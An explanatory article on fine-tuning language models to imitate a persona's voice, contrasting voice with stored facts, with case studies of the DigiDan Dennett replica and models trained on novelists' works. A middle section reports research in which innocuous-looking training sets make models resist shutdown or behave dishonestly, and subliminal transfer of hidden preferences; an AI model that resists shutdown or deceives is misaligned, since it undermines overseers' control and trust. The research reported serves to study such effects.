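# Fine-tuning a language model to a persona's voice, and how this differs from storing facts in its weights

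## How fine-tuning changes a model, and what counts as voice or fact

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to make a model better at a task, to teach it to decline dangerous requests, or to make it write like a particular person or character. To imitate a person or character, they gather texts written in that style, read each one, correct or discard the bad ones, and train the model on what remains. The trained model then presents a persona, a character with a manner, apparent values and apparent beliefs. Voice is the part of the persona that shows in wording, rhythm, tone and habits of argument.

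Texts written in a persona's voice also contain facts and opinions, such as the dates and addresses in a novelist's letters or a philosopher's claims about brains. Fine-tuning on these texts can teach a model this content along with the voice, and the content is then hard to find, check or correct. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour from earlier training, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon. Whether a model can learn the voice without these other effects depends first on how training changes the model.

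### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step, the model computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary coming next. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) writes the probability of a whole passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

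The probabilities come from the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research report from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

Nearly all current models are transformers, which arrange most of their weights in a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, so that the computation at "at" in "We shut at" can draw on "shut". The feed-forward part then processes each position by itself. In the notation of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and leaving out two constant terms, it computes

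$$FF(x) = \phi(x W_K)\, W_V$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the current position. Multiplying it by $W_K$ compares it with thousands of learned patterns, the keys. The function $\phi$ turns each comparison into a strength, and the layer adds up the corresponding rows of $W_V$, the values, weighted by those strengths. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, found that the keys correlate with recognisable patterns in the training text and that the values raise the probability of tokens likely to follow those patterns. Feed-forward layers like this one hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights.

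Geva and colleagues found a rough gradient across a model's layers, with shallow patterns in the lower layers and more semantic ones higher up, but this gradient provides no clear boundary between facts and manner. Researchers also disagree about which part of a layer matters most for knowledge. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, presents two hypotheses, one that knowledge is stored in the feed-forward layers and the other that attention plays the more important role.

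### The loss, and a museum guide

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of general text, most of it from the web. All later training is called post-training. Lambert shows the difference with an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush and then goes off topic, to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

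Both models produced the fact, and post-training changed the delivery. That observation lies behind the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which the paper *LIMA* proposed. It holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, and that later training only teaches it which format to use. If the hypothesis held in general, voice could be separated from fact with little effort. Lambert thinks it is wrong. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but points out that further training on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on reasoning tests, which is more than a superficial change. He also doubts that style can be separated from content: "Style is intertwined with what the information is."

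The most common way to give a model a voice is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict example texts token by token. Other post-training methods, such as preference training, use comparisons between answers. For example, a museum using SFT might want a guide persona that talks like a much-loved member of staff. One of its training texts might pair the visitor's question "When do you close?" with the answer "We shut at five, my dears."

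Software first wraps the pair in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for where the visitor's turn ends and the guide's begins. The model then processes the whole sequence and produces, at each position, its probabilities for the next token. Developers normally mask the question, so that only the tokens of the answer count. For each of those the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and adds up the negative logarithms:

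$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The question is $x$, the answer consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $L$ is the loss. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an unlikely token adds a lot. For every weight it is allowed to change, the program then works out which direction would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. Then it takes the next batch of texts. The steps are much smaller than in pre-training. In Lambert's example, the open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate (the setting that scales each step) of 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT.

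Suppose that before training, having got as far as "We shut at", the model gives "five" a probability of 0.20. Museums do often close at five, but also at four or six. The loss for that token is −log 0.20, or 1.61. Further along, after "my", the model gives "dears" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61. (The probabilities are made up, the logarithms are natural ones, and "dears" counts as a single token.)

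The loss is computed the same way for "five", which is a claim about the world, and "dears", which is a mannerism. It is larger for "dears" only because "dears" started with a lower probability. The model computes probabilities from raw scores, one for each token, and the loss pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.80 for "five" and 0.99 for "dears". After a few passes through the text, the model might give "five" a probability of 0.90 and "dears" 0.85, having learned a closing time and a form of address through the same calculation.

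### Training a small added part

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Many persona projects use a cheaper method instead, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $r$ (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the addition. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. With rank 64, $A$ is 64 × 4096 and $B$ is 4096 × 64, so the adapter trains 524,288 numbers, about 3 per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. One server can hold a single base model and many adapters, such as one for each persona.

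A small adapter has room for facts as well as a tone of voice. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has about 3 million trainable weights, and storing a museum's opening hours takes very few of them. Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at ranks from 1 to 512. With the right settings, LoRA learned just as well on small and medium-sized instruction sets, but it fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Adapters on the attention parts alone also did worse than adapters on the feed-forward parts, even with about the same number of trained weights (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion).

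*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that LoRA often underperforms full fine-tuning on mixed data and when a model is trained on one task after another, and that adapters typically use far less than their configured rank. LoRA may therefore have more difficulty with a writer's collected works, with fiction, letters and polemics from five decades, than with a few hundred answers in one guide's manner.

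Some evidence suggests that LoRA disturbs a model less than full fine-tuning does. Research reviewed in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that it shifts token probabilities less and causes less forgetting.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

A claim that probabilities shifted "less" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. It expresses how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. For each possible token, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average these logarithms, weighting each token by its probability under the first model:

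$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the two models assign the same probabilities everywhere, the result is zero. In the museum example, $P$ is the trained model, $Q$ is the original, and all tokens other than "five" are grouped together. The trained model gives "five" a probability of 0.90 and the rest 0.10, while the original gave them 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence at that position is 0.90 × log(0.90/0.20) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.80), or about 1.15. Swapping the two models gives about 1.36, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though practitioners often call it one.

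Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence of the model from the distribution of the training texts. SFT therefore trains the model to match the corpus as a whole, including facts such as closing times.

Researchers care about the measure partly because it may predict forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. One form is factual forgetting, in which a fine-tuned model wrongly answers questions it used to answer correctly. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a small network on images of digits and of clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and then tested it on the clothing. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence from the network before this further training, measured on the digit task, the results from all the training methods followed a single curve.

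The link between KL divergence and forgetting is looser in larger language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting when two varieties of SFT were compared. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six data points for each combination of model and task. A low KL divergence is a reasonable sign that a persona model has stayed close to its original, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the model's voice, such as its use of endearments, or the facts it stores, such as opening hours.

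### Building and reviewing a persona corpus

The training loss does not distinguish how the guide speaks from what she claims, so people have to separate the two in the texts before training. They first collect material, which might include recordings of the guide's tours, her letters to visitors and a talk she gave on local radio. Next, someone removes transcription errors, page headers and other people's words, because the model would also learn to imitate a visitor's complaints left in a transcript. Then an editor cuts the material into segments short enough to train on, keeping qualifiers such as "some people say" with the claims they introduce.

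Most of these segments are not replies to a question, so the editor or another language model writes a prompt that each one could plausibly answer. According to Lambert, prompts work best when they resemble the ones the finished model will receive. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from his course, Lambert also mentions pipelines that remove stock phrases such as "Certainly".

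In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) used a language model to generate training data for a conversational speech assistant. The model wrote questions and answers from sections of Wikipedia articles, then rewrote each answer in a chatty tone without changing its content. The pipeline sent back any rewrite that scored below 75 on the Flesch reading-ease scale for simplification, and dropped it after repeated failures. It also rejected questions too similar to earlier ones. Because the articles covered random subjects, the 10,000 finished pairs had little in common except their tone.

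With only 100 training pairs, most configurations gave conversational replies more than 90 per cent of the time on questions held back from training. Without this training, the models mostly failed, even with explicit instructions in the prompt. On the small open model, LoRA adapters on the attention layers alone were enough to teach a tone of voice, although Thinking Machines had found this to be the weaker placement.

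Marquardt and Brule also checked the content and saw no deterioration, but they measured it by the overall similarity in meaning between the model's answer and the expected one. This measure is poor at detecting factual errors. One of their training answers begins "Well, the pool closed down in 1967", and a reply that said 1968 would probably score almost the same.

In a human-reviewed corpus, a person approves, corrects or rejects each text. The reviewer checks whether the text sounds like the guide, whether its factual claims are true and will stay true, and whether it contains anything unsafe, such as a visitor's telephone number or advice to climb on the exhibits. A careful reviewer would flag "We shut at five, my dears", which sounds like the guide but states a closing time that may change. She could replace it with "Let me look up today's hours for you, my dears", and the museum's software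 could supply the current hours through retrieval, which places text from an outside store in the prompt.

### What the reviewer cannot see

Reviewers check these texts one at a time, but the model learns from all of them together. If sixty answers in a hundred contain "my dears", each may be charming on its own, but the finished model may still say it to a parent who has lost a child in the galleries. A reviewer could catch this by counting how often the phrase appears. Other effects of the whole set on the weights are much harder to find by counting.

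Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well experts can predict such effects. They used automated search to produce thousands of small training sets, each of about 150 question-and-answer pairs, that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on other prompts. One set consists of everyday questions with no hint of distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the sets and, for each set, picked one behaviour from a list of eight that they thought it would cause. They were right in 63 per cent of trials. Random guessing would have been right in 50 per cent, because many sets cause several of the behaviours.

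The test was hard by design, because the search favoured sets that automated auditors could not read correctly. Participants also worked faster than a real reviewer would, spending a median of 2.6 minutes on each set and going beyond the first ten texts in only about a third of trials. A frontier model reached 86 per cent on the same sets, partly by repeatedly naming "resisting shutdown", a behaviour that two-thirds of the sets happened to cause. Software may therefore help with the forecast. The problem also arises outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which became more dishonest because of a training set about business skills.

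Subliminal learning is an extreme case, because the training text contains only numbers. Researchers prompt one model to love a particular animal and have it continue lists of random numbers. They then train a second model on only the numbers, and it sometimes comes to favour the same animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raised the share of answers that mention wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent this way.

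No reviewer could have caught it, but the effect is fragile. It peaked at rank 32 in that experiment, shrank to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction the model had seen in training, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. A museum that trains on its guide's own words has little reason to worry about it. The effect is more relevant when another model wrote the corpus, as in Marquardt and Brule's pipeline.

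Reading the texts is therefore necessary and insufficient. The trained model needs testing as well, on questions far from the corpus.

### Where voice ends and fact begins

In the spring, the museum moves its closing time to six, but nobody updates the model. Visitors still get the answer "We shut at five, my dears," which matches the persona's voice as well as it did on the day of training but gives the wrong time.

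A voice is a tendency across many answers. A judge has to read a good number of them, because a single reply, with or without "my dears", does not prove whether the model has the voice. A fact is a specific claim that can be true, false or out of date. A judge can check it from one answer, but needs a source outside the model, such as the notice on the museum door. Voice also carries over to new subjects in a way that facts do not. A model trained on the guide's answers about paintings can use the same affectionate tone about the lifts, but it cannot work out the price of a ticket from the closing time.

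Some statements involve both voice and fact. Suppose the guide used to say that photography ruins a visit. As a remark about museums, this is an opinion that can't be settled by looking something up. As a report of what she thinks, it is a factual claim about her, which can be false or go out of date if she changes her mind. Her general impatience with gadgets is part of her voice. "As I told the Queen in 1987" is harder to classify, because it may be both her favourite catchphrase and a claim about an event that never took place. Her habit of arguing by counterexample is also part of her voice, but whether a battle she cites took place is a question of fact.

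Voice and fact can also affect each other in training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) ran twenty training sets, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness, through an untuned model and measured how strongly its internal activity pointed in directions associated with traits such as dishonesty and overconfidence. Within each subject, the dishonesty signal tended to rise with the wrongness of the texts (the median rank correlation was 0.80), and the traits that changed most after fine-tuning on false facts were already visible in these measurements before it. No single threshold separated good sets from bad. Still, a reviewer who lets false claims through because they are charming may be changing the model's character as well as its information.

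## A model trained on Daniel Dennett's collected works

In 2022 the philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel, with Matthew Crosby of the AI company DeepMind, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on most of Daniel Dennett's philosophical writing. The resulting model, DigiDan, was an early test of how much of a person fine-tuning can capture. Dennett, a philosopher who taught at Tufts University, wrote about consciousness, free will, evolution and religion for both specialists and general readers. He had agreed to the project and could answer the same questions as the model, so readers could compare his answers with DigiDan's. Crosby later left the project and Schwitzgebel's son David joined. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reported the full results.

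GPT-3 is weak by present standards, and later models trained on authors' complete works imitate them far better. The Dennett case is still worth describing in detail because much of it is public, including individual answers and how many experts mistook each one for Dennett's.

### Preparing the texts

Dennett gave the team a folder of scanned PDFs, web pages and Word documents. They converted everything to plain text, corrected the conversion errors by hand and deleted headers, footers, titles, footnotes and bibliographies (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022, *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*).

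The final corpus held 15 books and 269 articles, or about three million tokens. The team split it into 1,828 segments averaging roughly 1,640 tokens and trained for four epochs, or passes through the whole set. The model was Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and had already trained on nearly 500 billion tokens.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service required training data in pairs of prompts and completions. The museum guide's corpus had a visitor's question before each answer, but Dennett's books had no such questions, so the team left every prompt blank. They also tried using each segment as the prompt for the next one on Curie, a GPT-3 model a tenth the size, but this did not perform appreciably better.

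Training like this teaches a model to continue Dennett's prose, but not to answer questions. The prompt used after training got it to answer them. It contained the word "Interviewer" and the question, then a new line with "Dennett" and a colon. An interview transcript normally continues with the interviewee's reply at that point, so the model produced one.

The voice also depended on how the software picked each token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. The default was 0.7. When the team lowered it to 0.4 or 0.25 in early trials, the model favored more probable tokens, and its answers were blander than Dennett's and more evasive, with openings such as "There is no easy answer to this question".

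### Ten questions, five answers each

Dennett wrote a short reply to each of ten questions, on subjects such as God, free will and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. The researchers then put the same questions to the model and kept the first four usable answers to each, without selecting for quality. Under the rules in Schwitzgebel (2022), *Results*, an answer had to be no more than five words shorter than Dennett's, and it could not contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett". The researchers cut each answer at the first full stop after it reached that length. About a third of the outputs failed these rules. The team also made quotation marks and dashes uniform, so that typography would not reveal which answer was Dennett's.

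Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut three of the forty machine answers to the wrong length, and judged that excluding the affected questions would not materially change the result.

Participants saw all five answers to a question and guessed which was the philosopher's. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Group | People | Average correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
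| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 of 10 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 4.8 of 10 | 48% |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 1.2 of 5 | 24% |

The researchers had predicted that the experts would get at least 80 per cent right. None got all ten right, and only one got nine. The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, but they were not a random sample of the public. Among them, 64 per cent had read more than 100 pages of Dennett, and 57 per cent had a graduate degree in philosophy.

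Experts mistook a machine answer for Dennett's about half the time, but that figure overstates how good the imitation was. Their wrong guesses were spread over four machine answers, each of which drew about 12 per cent of the choices on average, while Dennett's own answer drew about four times as many. On a five-point scale of how much an answer resembled what Dennett might say, the experts gave his answers 3.5 and the model's 2.3. They also judged single paragraphs, and Schwitzgebel stressed that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge converses with the machine. He had no doubt that experts would have identified DigiDan in a longer exchange.

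*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* notes that Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry" in some of his answers, which could give those answers away as his. One blog reader noticed this partway through the quiz and attributed the difference to the model's training data, since books refer to people by their surnames. The experts found the question about Chalmers the second easiest.

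The model had learned from the corpus how Dennett wrote for publication, but the test compared its answers with his quick replies to colleagues. This difference could also make Dennett's own answers harder to recognize. Another reader noted that people who knew him from his books might not expect such short, quippy answers. On free will, for example, he told the questioner that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them already has it, and that if the questioner lost this ability, "We'd have to institutionalize you." Schwitzgebel found this witty, but others thought it read like a computer glitch.

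### Checking for copied text

A model that had memorised its training texts could pass the test by reciting them, and the experts would then have mistaken passages Dennett had already written for his new answers. *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes two checks for recitation.

The first used Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker that is also designed to detect paraphrase. The model's answers had an overall similarity score of 5 per cent, and scores below 10 to 15 per cent are considered normal for original work. Turnitin marked no passage as similar to the fine-tuning texts. Because its method is secret, the team also searched for every string of six or more words that the answers shared with the corpus. They found 21, most of them stock phrases of analytic philosophy, such as "of course it begs the question",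 and a few containing book titles. The longest, at eleven words, is "in my new book intuition pumps and other tools for thinking".

A commenter asked how much Dennett's own ten answers repeated his earlier work. That would be a useful baseline, since philosophers reuse phrases too. Even without that comparison, the checks make it unlikely that the model succeeded by reciting his work. Fine-tuning had enabled GPT-3 to write new sentences that sounded like Dennett.

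### A book due next year

New sentences can be false. For example, one of the model's answers to the free-will question begins, "I am working on a book entitled Freedom Evolves, which will appear next year." The book had appeared in 2003, nineteen years before the test.

The statement most likely comes from something Dennett wrote shortly before publication, when it was true. The team had cleaned the corpus for layout but had not checked it for outdated claims, whereas the museum's reviewer had checked for outdated closing times. The cleaning may have made the problem worse by removing titles and bibliographies, which often show when a text was written. A blank prompt doesn't supply a date either. The model learned from decades of statements about "next year" with little to show which year each one meant.

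Checks for copying do not catch this kind of error. No six-word string from the announcement is on the list of matches, so the model put the outdated claim in mostly new words. The longest string it copied is also outdated, because *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* came out in 2013 and was no longer Dennett's "new book" in 2022. A human reviewer could have flagged both phrases before training, which matters because an outdated fact is hard to remove from the weights afterwards.

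The same answer also mentioned "what I call the illusion of free will". Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, meaning he held that free will is real and can exist in a world governed by cause and effect. In another answer to the same question, the model wrote plainly that we have free will. A third answer from the model was the experts' favourite, with 11 of 25 votes. It made the standard compatibilist point that there are different types of freedom.

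The early trials had already produced contradictory answers. When the team asked four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience, two answers leaned towards yes and two towards no. Strasser and her colleagues thought all four missed his position, which was that a machine could in principle be conscious but that "phenomenal consciousness" is a misleading concept. They also foresaw that a model trained on Dennett's books might present an opponent's view as his, because the books describe many views he rejected.

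Another failure was an answer about animal suffering, which the experts gave an average of 1.20, close to the bottom of the scale ("not at all like what Dennett might say"). Ordinary participants, who did not know which philosopher the model was imitating, gave it 2.18. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that these participants were also near chance in the main test. They could not have been expected to recognise Dennett's views, but neither could many people who might consult a philosopher chatbot. The experts rejected the answer because they knew what Dennett thought about animals, which they could not have learned from the answer's voice.

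A single fact could help a reader who knew nothing else about Dennett. One commenter on the blog, who had never heard of him, picked out his answer about free will partly by knowing that *Freedom Evolves* came out in 2003.

### When the person changes his mind

The experts had the most trouble with the question of whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the old-fashioned method "is still the best: have a baby." Only five experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a machine-written answer with a reference to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's work and the claim that some existing robots already had beliefs, and eight chose another machine-written answer.

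The experts had good reason. For much of his career Dennett was known for the intentional stance, the view that a thing has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He explicitly included chess computers. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), Schwitzgebel says the model's answer was arguably truer to the corpus than Dennett's own, because Dennett had become more sceptical about AI late in life but his late writings made up a small part of the training set. Schwitzgebel suggests that a replica is a snapshot or an average of a person's output over time.

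Dennett may have changed his mind less than this suggests. In 2022 he told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still thought chess computers were very limited agents with beliefs about where the pieces stood. If so, the experts preferred the model's answer partly because Dennett had put his own view badly. Either way, a claim that a model is faithful to Dennett needs to specify a date, because the model could match his views in 1987, his views in 2022 or a blend of the two that he never held.

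A commenter proposed giving recent texts more weight in training, or recording the date of each one. Schwitzgebel thought the extra weighting should be possible but warned that relying too heavily on a small set of texts could make the model's output strange or unstable.

### Speaking in a real person's voice

The researchers agreed with Dennett not to publish any generated text without his consent, not to give third parties access to the model, and not to keep it after his death. Dennett died in April 2024. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, report that the team then deleted DigiDan.

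In the Vice article *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Strasser said that building a replica of someone without asking them would be ethically wrong. That doesn't settle what to do about dead authors, who cannot be asked. Strasser and her colleagues considered whether a researcher who has bought an author's books may train a model on them and publish its output, and how much say the author's heirs should have, but gave no firm answer.

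Consent to the training also does not settle how to present the output. In *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) asked, among other questions, to what extent it could ever be acceptable to present a model's answers as an author's view. They advised checking every output from models of this generation against the author's original work, and thought that responsible use would require expert knowledge of that work. This rather limits the model's appeal, since the people best able to catch its errors need it least. Strasser and colleagues worried especially about students who might consult the replica instead of reading the books.

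Karpus and Strasser accept part of the comparison between a replica and a book, both of which can carry an author's ideas to people the author never met. But they point out that a book presents those ideas in words the author chose and leaves the interpretation to the reader. A chatbot generates new wording, which involves some interpretation outside the author's control. Readers of DigiDan's answers could not tell from the wording whether an answer stated Dennett's view or only a plausible guess at it.

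Dennett thought most of the machine answers were "pretty good" and would have endorsed a few, but he told Vice that some were nonsense or got his arguments wrong. He called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted legislation against some uses of such systems. The checks for copied text answer the charge that the model plagiarizes wording, but they do not settle whether a model that reproduces someone's way of arguing has taken something from him.

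A year later his warnings were much stronger. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous excerpted in *Dennett on AI*, he called for a ban on making or passing along "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human beings. He also wanted watermarks to expose the fakes, severe penalties for removing the watermarks, and liability for the companies behind the fakes. His main fear, as he explained in Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), was that people would no longer know whom to trust.

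Some readers thought Dennett had undercut his own argument. By his theory, a chatbot has beliefs if it is useful to treat it as having them, so they asked what makes it counterfeit. One commenter on Daily Nous replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, and that one can grant a machine beliefs and still forbid it to pose as a human. This seems right, and it also explains how he could lend his name to DigiDan. His proposed ban was aimed at deception, and the researchers had labelled DigiDan as a model and kept it away from the public.

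### Later replicas

Replicas from 2025 and 2026 differ from DigiDan in their source material and their judges. Many use private messages instead of published books. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes IMPersona, which builds imitations from a person's text messages, through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, and has them chat with people who know that person. IMPersona's prompt also includes the day's date, which DigiDan's interview prompt did not.

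*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitates one of the paper's authors without fine-tuning, by retrieving from a ten-year archive of messages. Friends and colleagues of the author chatted with two partners at once and had to say which was the real one. In 7 of 10 rounds they chose the system over a human friend impersonating the author, and in 13 of 20 they chose the author over the system. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study cannot show that the system was as convincing as the author. Live conversation is still a much harder test than the single paragraphs that the Dennett experts read.

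Other evaluations measure voice and content separately. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital replicas, scores mindset separately from vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. The Individual Turing Test, which Wellyanto and colleagues review, asked a volunteer's acquaintances to rank possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Fine-tuning did better at everyday chat style, while methods that looked up the volunteer's stored messages or memories did better on personal opinions and preferences.

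## Models trained on the complete works of thirty authors

DigiDan imitated one philosopher, Dennett, and experts chose his own answer far more often than any single machine-written one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a much larger test, with newer models and fifty literary authors to imitate, including Virginia Woolf, Han Kang, Haruki Murakami and Tony Tulathimutte. The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing.

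The researchers and five doctoral students in English prepared a brief for each author, with twenty sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a summary of another passage by the same author. Three of the writers then turned the summary into a passage of up to 450 words in that author's style. They were paid $75 each and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same brief.

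For thirty living authors, the researchers also bought the complete works as e-books and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then used the description as the prompt and the passage as the answer. Dennett's books had no questions to use as prompts, but this method creates a prompt for each passage. The researchers left the passage used in the test out of the training data.

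The 28 writers then served as expert readers, though never of their own work, alongside 516 general readers with college degrees. Each reader compared an unlabeled human text with an unlabeled AI text and had to pick one based on either quality or style. They saw the author's original passage only when judging style.

### What an odds ratio of 8 means

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If readers pick the AI text in 74 of 100 pairs, the odds of picking it are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the odds of picking the human text are 26 to 74, or 0.35. Dividing 2.85 by 0.35 gives an odds ratio of about 8. A ratio of 1 means readers have no preference, and a ratio below 1 means they prefer the human text.

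In a choice between two texts, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, so it looks more lopsided than the choices were. An odds ratio of 8 means that readers preferred the AI text about three times in four. The table therefore also gives the share of choices that went to the AI text. (The shares for prompting follow from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic.)

| Readers and question | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
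|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference on both style and quality, but much more strongly on style. General readers had already slightly preferred the prompted texts for quality, and fine-tuning widened the model's lead.

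The models beat people imitating authors such as Han Kang, but they were not compared with the authors themselves. The researchers excluded the authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online. The comparison was also uneven, because fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as the brief contained. Readers judged the fine-tuned texts only after GPT-4o had corrected their grammar and smoothed awkward constructions, and after the researchers had regenerated any that copied the original or left out part of the summary.

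Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reused the same excerpts and the same 28 experts, added 131 lay judges, and counted the majority verdict on each pair. The experts preferred the human text for quality in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the AI text came from prompting, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI text in 62.2 per cent of pairs for quality and 81.1 per cent for style. The study isn't an independent replication, but it adds the judges' reasons for their preferences.

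Lay judges mostly praised texts that flowed and were easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Experts wrote more and pointed to particular images, the narrator's perspective and the rhythm of sentences. When 21 of the experts later learned which texts had come from a model, some doubted their own standards, and one said they had been "looking primarily for just readability".

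### Removing the assistant's habits

Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted texts, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones (one of thirty) and none of the human texts.

Before this fine-tuning, post-training had already given GPT-4o the manner of an agreeable assistant. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a writing tool, lists what writers dislike in the prose of such models, including repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext and moralising endings. Even when a prompt asks for Murakami's style, the model's weights still make the assistant's usual phrases likely.

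Fine-tuning directly lowers the probability of those phrases. Suppose an author wrote "a sense of damp", and after "a sense of" the model gives "wonder" a probability of 0.60 and "damp" 0.01. Training raises the score of "damp", as it did for "dears" in the museum example, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. The score of "wonder" therefore falls most, so the step that teaches the author's word also corrects the assistant's strongest habits most.

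*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used the differences between an author's tokens and the model's probabilities to correct the output scores as the model writes, without changing its weights. On paper titles, news headlines and paraphrased tweets, this did about as well as fine-tuning a model for each author. The corrections also pointed in much the same direction as the changes made by fine-tuning (a cosine similarity of 0.875, where 1 would be the same direction). A voice therefore might not need to be stored in the weights, though headlines and tweets are very different from novels.

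Expert readers chose prompted texts less often when Pangram rated them as more machine-made. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of that link, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4 per cent. After fine-tuning, the share due to clichés fell to 1.3 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of such quirks, but most of the experts' aversion to the prompted texts remains unexplained.

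Losing the assistant's habits can't fully explain why the models beat the human imitators on style. The humans didn't have those habits either, so losing them should only have brought the models level. The models' lead suggests that they had also learned something about each author. Testing a model on the wrong author, such as one trained on Murakami and asked to imitate Sally Rooney, would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include this comparison.

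### What the readers had no reason to check

A 450-word passage can show a voice, but it reveals little about plot or whether a model can sustain that voice for a whole book. It also gives readers little chance to notice a false statement. The summary supplied the content, and nobody asked whether anything the model added to it was true.

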